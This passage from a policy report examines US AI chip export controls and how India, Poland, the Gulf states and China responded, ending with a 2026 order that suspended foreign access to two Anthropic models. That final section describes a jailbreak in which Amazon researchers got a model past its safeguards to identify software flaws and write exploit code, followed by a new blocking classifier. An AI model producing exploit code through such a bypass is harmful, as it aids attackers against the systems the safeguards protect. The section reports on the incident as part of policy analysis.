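The caps would not have held the mission back either. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, Sahu and Rao (2025) found that the 10,000 to 18,000 chips the government then planned to deploy were far below the limits. American companies were the most likely to hit the caps. A Carnegie Endowment article from April 2025 describes the predominant view in India as a worry that the rule would stop American firms from building AI infrastructure there. More favourable treatment under the American system would have solved that problem, but a larger national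 programme would not have.

Sahu and Rao mostly advised India to comply. They recommended that it seek trusted status for its most important projects, negotiate assurances with Washington and help smaller firms pay for the security upgrades. They suggested exploring alternatives based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, only in the long term.

India has since moved further towards making its own chips. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that in July 2026 the government approved a second semiconductor programme worth 127,500 crore rupees, about twelve times the AI mission's budget. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that by November it was finalising plans for an Indian AI chip. Because the Diffusion rule restricted chips, these efforts are more plausibly a defensive response than the AI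 mission is. However, the approval came fourteen months after the rule's repeal. When the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, defended building AI at home in October 2026, he spoke of "strategic autonomy" and of foreign models learning from Indian data. The rule may have contributed to the concern about autonomy, but officials did not single it out in their statements.

### Poland, Switzerland and Portugal

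Polish ministers objected strongly to a limit they did not expect to reach. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, said Poland would use less than 10% of its allowance in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). He thought the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, but that arbitrary American decisions made long-term planning uncertain. In the decision model above, he was worried about p, the risk of losing access later, and hardly about c, the present burden.

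According to the model, such a worry can justify a fallback, but Poland responded by lobbying. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, complained that Washington had not consulted a loyal ally and asked both the foreign minister and the European Commission to act, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. The Polish Information Processing Society, a professional body, wrote to the American embassy asking for first-tier status, citing Poland's arms purchases and its part in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq (Polskie Towarzystwo Informatyczne's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025)). Talks with the new administration were due to run until mid-May, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025).

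Some Polish politicians wondered whether Poland could earn better terms. One member of parliament asked whether the limits were so strict because Poland had not yet passed a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers. Standerski (2025) answered the question in writing.

Poland had already announced a domestic AI programme in November 2024. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) describes a 1 billion zloty (€235 million) plan that includes a Polish language model.

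Switzerland also lobbied for full access to AI chips. Its economic affairs secretariat hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. The Swiss model Apertus came out in September 2025, after the repeal, but the universities behind it had launched their joint AI initiative in December 2023. Portugal was also in the middle tier, as was every country that had joined the EU since 2004, according to Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), *USA nakładają ograniczenia na eksport zaawansowanych układów scalonych*. Portugal's prime minister had announced a Portuguese-language model, Amália, two months before the rule.

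All four countries were already building AI, and the clearest new responses were diplomatic. This is evidence that the rule did not provoke a quick defensive reaction, but only weak evidence about whether it would have provoked one over time. The rule was due to take effect 120 days after its release, when a new president would be in office. The head of India's semiconductor association said at the time that the incoming administration might amend it (Republic World, 2025). Governments could easily wait and lobby, while a new national programme would have taken years. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) forecast in April 2025 that American restrictions would drive independent AI projects in other countries, but four months of an unenforced rule is too little to test that forecast.

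The allies' lobbying may have helped bring about the repeal. When the Commerce Department announced it, the department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. But it also cited the burden on American companies, and Nvidia and Oracle had campaigned hard against the rule, so it is unclear how much the allies' lobbying contributed.

### The Gulf states

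The UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted far more chips than Poland or Switzerland did, and they had close ties with China. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to both countries, because officials feared that Chinese organisations would rent computing power there or buy chips through shell companies.

The American government granted some licences to export Nvidia chips to the UAE only after months of negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the Diffusion rule describes breaking with Huawei and other Chinese firms as part of what G42 had to do to get the chips. The need for government approval helps to explain why G42 went further than its contract with Microsoft required.

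Microsoft called the contract an intergovernmental assurance agreement, though only companies signed it. The Biden administration tried and failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE government, and both Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for licences, according to a later Carnegie Endowment article. G42 had thus given up its Chinese suppliers before it had a secure supply of American chips.

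The United States and the UAE made a broader deal in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the UAE. They announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing there. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips. It also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, a commercial term unrelated to safety.

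Saudi Arabia followed a similar course. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh, and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips for a first phase. Saudi Arabia and the United States signed an AI partnership in November 2025. The US Commerce Department then allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. This was well below the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement, although that figure included chips for American companies operating there.

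By late 2026, Gulf data centres still needed licences for the chips, with security and reporting duties attached, and also had to follow the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Most of these terms concern China or theft, and customer screening in the Gulf has mainly aimed to keep Chinese users out.

### Did the Gulf states build models because of the conditions?

Both states have trained models of their own, and the dates help to show whether American terms were the cause.

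| Model | Developer | Release | Chip conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May 2023 | Before the US required licences for the Gulf |
| ALLaM | Saudi Data and AI Authority | On IBM's platform by May 2024 | Licences required, no broad agreement |
| K2 Think | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and G42, Abu Dhabi | September 2025 | After the May 2025 deal, before the November licences |

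Falcon's developers trained it before the conditions existed, so the UAE cannot have started building its own models in response to them. They used Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud, which suggests they were not trying to avoid American suppliers. It is less clear whether the conditions prompted ALLaM. It came out after the licence requirement, but work on it may have begun earlier, and some versions started from Meta's Llama 2. K2 Think came out when the UAE's relations with Washington were at their warmest.

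A better explanation is that the Gulf states complied in order to build faster. In the decision model, a domestic programme is a substitute for foreign supply. But Gulf data centres run on American chips, so refusing the terms would have shrunk the domestic programme too.

The sequence of events fits this reading. G42 gave up Huawei and got licences, and both countries then made broader commitments and got permission to buy more chips. Their largest projects have all relied on American chips. If either country had put its main effort into replacing those chips, that would have counted against this reading. However, G42 also gained $1.5 billion and a powerful commercial partner, so chips were not its only reason to accept the conditions.

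Without the conditions, the UAE would probably have done much the same, but sooner. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and could easily afford the chips. The licences delayed its purchases and steered it away from Chinese equipment. But there is little sign that they gave it the ambition to build its own AI programme, so the programme is not a defensive response on the definition used here.

### Did the conditions push buyers towards China?

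Nvidia and Oracle argued that the Diffusion rule would give most of the world's AI market to Chinese companies, because buyers facing American paperwork would turn to the only other large supplier. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reports a similar warning from industry experts in Poland. Nvidia and Oracle had sales at stake, but their argument follows from the theory that a recipient with a second supplier is more likely to switch than to build its own AI programme.

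American officials said that China could not yet export many advanced chips because it did not have enough for itself. The Carnegie Endowment found in January 2025 that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, but warned that the American advantage could shrink as Chinese production grew. In 2026, CNAS judged that a national computing centre outside China could hardly do without American technology, which suggests that the advantage had not shrunk much.

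In the best-documented case, pressure increased reliance on American suppliers, as G42 dropped Huawei to keep access to Nvidia. Trusted status under the Diffusion rule would have had a similar effect. Sahu and Rao expected that Indian companies building data centres under that status would become so tied to American hardware and software that switching to Huawei would be costly and impractical.

Buyers may have stayed with American chips even if they were not content with American terms. On the day it repealed the rule, the Commerce Department warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A government that wanted to switch then had to consider how the United States would react, as well as the quality and supply of Huawei's chips.

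Chinese suppliers have done better with open-weight models than with hardware, because anyone can download the models without a US licence. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment but still helped build K2 Think, one of the UAE's best-known models, which is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen.

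## What does China's response to US export controls show?

The best evidence on how firms react to losing foreign technology comes from a US rule that, in June 2007, restricted exports to China of certain dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Chinese customs, business and patent records to follow the firms that had been importing these goods.

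The 2007 rule was formally a condition, but in practice it came close to denial. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that their goods were going to a military use, and Chinese buyers could apply for advance approval as "validated end-users". Most Chinese firms could not meet the requirements for this approval. Many American exporters could not work out their customers' links to the armed forces, so they avoided any sale that might lead to a fine or a court case.

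### Importers hit by the 2007 rule

A July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 types of product. After public comments, officials removed 18 and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 removed products but none of the 59. Both groups had been buying goods that US officials had considered restricting, so this comparison is much fairer than one with Chinese firms in general.

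The researchers used data on about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013. As in the invented example of Norland and Estmark, they subtracted the comparison group's change from the affected group's. They allowed for lasting differences between firms, yearly changes in each county and the possibility that firms already growing or patenting quickly would have changed differently anyway. The two groups were still not identical. Officials chose which products to remove based on their military use, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them.

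The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1% and those in other fields by 41.6%, which suggests that firms were changing what they made as well as copying the restricted goods. Private firms accounted for most of the increase, but the sample contained too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

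Chinese companies that supplied the affected importers also responded. Their patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361%, while their other applications hardly changed. The percentage is so large because they filed very few such applications before the rule. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every fifty firms to one for every eleven. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax invoices issued in 2014, seven years after the rule, so a company that won its customers by inventing a substitute would count as a supplier from the start. This could exaggerate the effect.

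Patent applications measure attempts to protect inventions, not whether a product works, whether it sells or how it compares with the American original. Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose too. Copying is an unlikely explanation for this because Chinese law does not allow patents on technology already known abroad. But the study leaves open whether the inventions led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% compared with the other group.

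China also had a patenting boom from 2007 to 2011, and electronics and telecoms firms were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons. Electrical machinery was the largest category among the restricted goods but not among the removed ones, so the boom might explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues partly dealt with this by matching firms on industry, size and earlier research. The increase in patents remained after matching, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so the patent result is more reliable.

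### Companies on the Entity List

Since 2018 the United States has relied much more on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the list, which now includes more than a thousand Chinese organisations. For most of these, officials refuse licences by default.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the US export control list with similar companies that were not on it. All were traded on the Shanghai or Shenzhen stock exchange, and the study covered 2015 to 2022. They found no significant change in R&D spending after the US added a company to the list. The company's government subsidies rose by about 23% and its total assets fell by about 6%, but a second method did not confirm the fall in assets.

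The fall in assets may explain why some earlier studies found that listing encouraged research. Those studies measured R&D as a share of assets. If a company keeps its R&D budget constant while its assets shrink by 6%, that share rises by about 6% without any extra research.

Hayakawa and Yang also separated companies whose licences officials reviewed case by case from those facing a presumption of denial. This is the closest available comparison between a condition and a denial within one country. R&D spending did not change significantly in either group. The companies reviewed case by case built up their inventories, probably to prepare for tighter rules, while those facing denial received more state subsidies. But the study covers only about a year after listing, which is too short for most research programmes to show results.

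US export controls can do severe financial damage to Chinese companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 companies on a US export control list with similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies shrank without becoming more likely to fail. However, a company needed at least three years of accounts after listing to enter the sample, so any that collapsed quickly were left out. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough data.

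| | Liu and colleagues | Hayakawa and Yang | Albertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 59 types of dual-use goods | Controlled goods for named companies | Controlled goods for named companies |
| Comparison group | Importers of 18 goods removed from the draft | Similar unlisted companies | Similar unlisted companies |
| Years | 2000–2013 | 2015–2022 | 2012–2024 |
| Main results | Patents up 41%, R&D up 49% | R&D unchanged, subsidies up 23% | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

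### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule affected thousands of manufacturers, including many that had never done research and could start. The Entity List mostly targets high-tech companies, which already did a lot of research and had less room to expand it. Listing also affects every controlled item a company buys and may scare off customers as well as suppliers. A company that loses half its revenue has less money for research, even if it wants to replace American parts.

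Liu and colleagues found that the increase in patenting grew over six years, so a study that stops after one year could easily miss it. Sales can also fall while invention rises. Albertson and colleagues did not measure R&D, but they suspect that new patents explain why listed companies' intangible assets partly recovered after four or five years.

Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones may also hide an effect. After 2018 any Chinese technology company could see that it might be listed next. If unlisted companies increased their research for that reason, the comparison would show no difference even though American policy had raised research in both groups. Hayakawa and Yang mention this possibility, which also arose with Norland's neighbour.

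Huawei's R&D spending rose after the United States listed the company in 2019, but it had risen faster before. It grew by 23% between 2019 and 2022, from 131.6 billion yuan to 161.5 billion, compared with 70% between 2015 and 2018. The increase alone is therefore no evidence that the listing caused it, although people often cite Huawei as a company that responded to American pressure with more research. The spending is still impressive given how much Huawei's sales suffered.

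The three studies suggest that losing access to foreign goods can lead firms to look for substitutes, especially over several years, but also makes some firms much smaller. None of the studies measures whether China ended up with better technology than it would have had without the controls.

### The offer of H20 and H200 chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia kept selling weaker chips there, including the H20, which it designed to stay within the limits. In 2025 the US government banned H20 sales to China, then allowed them again within months.

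By then the Chinese government had its own doubts about the H20. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the summons followed allegations about Nvidia's chips and calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking technology. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that they contained any such "backdoor".

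The decision model predicts this kind of objection. However, the tracking requirement was only a proposal, not a condition of US sales of the H20, so Chinese officials were reacting to what a supplier might do later.

In the following months, China's government barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump offered China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

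The offer came with the conditions on military use, customer screening and volume described earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security also required exporters to list any remote users from China and several other countries, and required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment inside the United States. The chips therefore had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which also allowed the American government to collect its 25% charge.

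Chinese policy on the H200 then changed repeatedly. Officials held emergency meetings in December and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they planned to allow some commercial purchases but exclude the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, according to Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, which cites Bloomberg. By March, China had given full approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

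By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) says that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In August Tencent and ByteDance received 10,000 each but could use them only in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026).

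By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At about $37,500 per chip, based on server prices that CNA quotes from a year earlier, the stockpile would be worth over $20 billion. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

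Later in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason. Meanwhile, the United States introduced the rule on rented computing power, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies therefore faced new limits on renting American chips abroad while their own government was limiting purchases at home.

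### How good are China's own chips?

Chinese chip makers have taken a large share of China's AI chip market, but estimates of that share vary widely. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. The table combines IDC's estimates with several others collected in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

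| Estimate | Period | Share of Chinese AI chip market |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2024 | Nvidia 66% |
| Guancha | 2025 | Nvidia 55% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Nvidia 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% |
| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | Nvidia 8% |
| TrendForce forecast | 2026 | All foreign suppliers about 10% |

The estimates differ partly because the firms measure different things. IDC and Guancha count all AI chips equally, whereas TrendForce looks at the high end of the market. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company's share was zero. All the estimates show the same trend, though, and domestic makers had probably passed half of the market by mid-2026.

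IDC's growth rates also imply that total shipments were about 5% higher than a year earlier, so domestic chips made up for the missing Nvidia chips in number. They may not have made up for the missing computing power, which depends on how fast each chip is and how well thousands of them work together.

Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by less in running models than in training them. Running a finished model (inference) can be split among many modest chips, and Chinese products do this reasonably well. Training a leading model requires a large group of fast chips to work together for weeks. CNA reported in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200, especially for training with Nvidia's software, and the H200 is itself a generation behind Nvidia's best. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) similarly described Nvidia as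 dominant in training the most advanced models.

Some large Chinese AI projects now run without Nvidia chips. For example, the developer Zhipu has opened a one-gigawatt data centre with several groups of 10,000 non-Nvidia chips, according to BGR. Software is also becoming less of an obstacle. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has published tools to help other developers use them, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

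The same article quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, who accepts that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but argues that their supply is guaranteed. He also says that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, let alone compete with Nvidia abroad. Xu has an obvious interest in praising secure domestic supply, but no commercial reason to exaggerate a shortage of his own products.

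### Did China refuse chips that its companies wanted?

Chinese companies wanted the H200. Alibaba and ByteDance asked Nvidia about large orders within days of Trump's announcement and later expressed interest in more than 200,000 chips. By October 2026 unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Universities, data centre companies and organisations linked to the armed forces were looking for H200s on the grey market before the United States allowed sales.

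The government still allowed some foreign chips. According to a July report cited by CNA, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. In the terms used earlier, China was hedging in training, where its own chips were weakest, and moving towards exit in inference, where it was keeping the market for domestic producers.

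That division suggests that security was not the government's only concern. If it had been, it would have made sense to keep the H200 out of military and government systems and let other companies buy freely, roughly as the January plan proposed. Limits on private internet companies make more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Huawei and its domestic competitors. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts such limits, because each company that buys Nvidia chips weakens the domestic alternative.

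The American arguments for selling the chips may have strengthened that motive, because they gave China reason to think the sales would hold back its own chip industry. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that officials led by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that sales would discourage Huawei from trying harder to catch up. Trump also said that they would reduce demand for Chinese chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January Sacks was saying China was "rejecting" the H200.

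Security probably mattered as well. Engadget reports that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s had to pass through the United States. They took that route mainly because of the 25% charge, so a commercial term led to a security objection. An exporter could perhaps have eased some of this concern by having the chips tested somewhere both governments trusted.

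There is much less evidence that Beijing objected to the terms closest to safety. The reported concerns are about dependence, remote control and tampering, not the duty to screen customers. The ban on military use hardly conflicted with China's own plan to keep the H200 out of its armed forces. But Engadget says that unexplained changes on the American side triggered the guidance in May, so a specific term may have played some part.

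China restricted H200 chips that its companies wanted and that the United States had offered with conditions, but the case does not show that it did so because the conditions were too strict. China might have restricted the chips even if they had come with no conditions, since unrestricted sales would have threatened Huawei's market even more.

### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China wanted to make its own advanced technology long before 2022. Its ten-year industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to lead the world in high-tech manufacturing, and Hayakawa and Yang note that the Entity List mainly targets fields central to that plan, such as semiconductors and AI. On this view, American controls followed the Chinese programme and may have been partly a response to it. Western limits on technology exports to China also go back to the Cold War, so there is no period without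 controls to use as a baseline.

But China's self-sufficiency plans did not by themselves create a market for Chinese chips. Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 95% at its peak, when those plans already existed. Companies that could buy the better foreign product did so, as expected from the earlier argument about good access. The controls removed the best competitor, which gave Chinese chip makers large customers who had no better option, and experience in serving them.

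The controls most plausibly sped up a programme already under way and made it more urgent. ServerNews links the change in 2025 to the H20 ban, which it says alarmed the Chinese government and led it to push companies towards domestic chips. If that is right, the withdrawal of a weak chip that China had been allowed to buy affected policy more than the long-standing denial of stronger ones. This would fit the prediction that sudden withdrawal damages trust more than an equally burdensome condition.

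More recent changes are harder to attribute to the United States. In December 2025 TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and by August it expected nearly 90%. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 between the two forecasts, so tighter American controls cannot explain the increase. TrendForce credits improvements in manufacturing and the Chinese government's encouragement of domestic chips. Both may be delayed effects of earlier controls, but they also show that a protected industry can keep growing after the original restriction loosens.

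Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Washington's shift from outright denial to managed access, partly in the apparent hope of slowing China's push for independence. By then Chinese producers had customers, experience and political support to defend. The same offer might have kept China buying in 2022, but three years later China had come to expect restrictions.

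### What carries over to friendly countries?

Few countries could copy China's response. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI chips to China in 2025, enough to support several competing designers. Poland did not expect even the Diffusion rule's cap of about 50,000 chips to limit it at first. A national chip for a market that size would have few customers to pay for its development. China also already had engineers and large manufacturers, and according to Patria.cz, its government was preparing up to $70 billion in new support for the chip industry.

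Rivalry matters as much as size. By Drezner's reasoning, China would gain less from giving way than a friendly state would. Most Chinese companies on the Entity List also had no realistic way to earn a licence, whereas G42 got its chips after it removed Huawei's equipment. A friendly state that can get access by meeting a condition has a good reason to comply. Judging by the companies that Hayakawa and Yang studied, it may also take a modest precaution, such as keeping a larger stock of chips.

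The 2007 rule shows how export controls could also cut off friendly countries. American exporters gave up lawful sales because they could not be sure who their customers were, which turned a licence requirement into something close to a ban. The November 2026 rule relies on similar checks. According to National Law Review, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers and must treat missing information as a warning sign. A small data centre in Thailand or Brazil could lose its supplier because the sale is not worth the paperwork and risk, even if it has no Chinese customers. Its government would then face a loss of supply that the US government had not decided to impose.

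Friendly governments could also see the United States ban exports of the H20 chip to China and then allow them again within a year. They had less reason than China to expect the same treatment, but their access to chips depended on the same officials.

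## What did other countries do when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off worldwide, and friendly governments learned how quickly US officials could end their access. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, but by then politicians in several countries had said the episode showed why they needed AI of their own. However, some of the programmes that people link to the cut-off began before it, and many of the same governments were trying to get more American AI at the time.

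### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, two months before the government restricted access, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would get the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

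Foreign governments and companies were soon clamouring for Mythos too, so that they could secure their own code, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI*. On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the same day that his government had signed up, as Boynton (2026) reports in *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

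Glasswing is one of the few real examples of a safety condition. Its stated aim was to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, and organisations Anthropic selected could get the model by meeting its requirements. The foreign governments that faced this condition mostly asked for access.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with a cyberattack.

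### The order of 12 June

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would stay available.

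Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had never used such grounds for a licence rule covering every foreigner in every country, and it had stated in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order.

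The decision also involved few people. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and were not legally required to. An ally would have had no obvious opportunity to object.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious it was and what happened next.

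Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

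The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

Anthropic says the government called at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The company had told officials about the release several times beforehand, and they had not objected. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

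Anthropic appears to have the stronger technical argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Anthropic was testing its own product, but some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

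Another explanation is that the jailbreak prompted the order but was not the main reason for it. Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had already lost trust in Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news reports suggested that this was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

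The administration and Anthropic had also been in a dispute since early 2026 over the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have made officials less patient, but it cannot explain why they soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too.

If the jailbreak caused the order, other governments could expect better safeguards to prevent another order. But if the main worry was who had access to Mythos, foreign customers were part of the problem, and their access would depend on whether Washington trusted them.

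### How access returned

Lutnick loosened the order in a second letter on 26 June. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

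The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide got it back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to test future models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research.

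Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU regained access only in September, after months of negotiations, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026). The report does not name the model, but it must be Mythos 5, because Fable 5 had been available in Europe since July.

OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 series, also reached Americans first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch, the first such request before a model's release. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that all the partners were based in the United States,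 although their employees abroad could also use the models.

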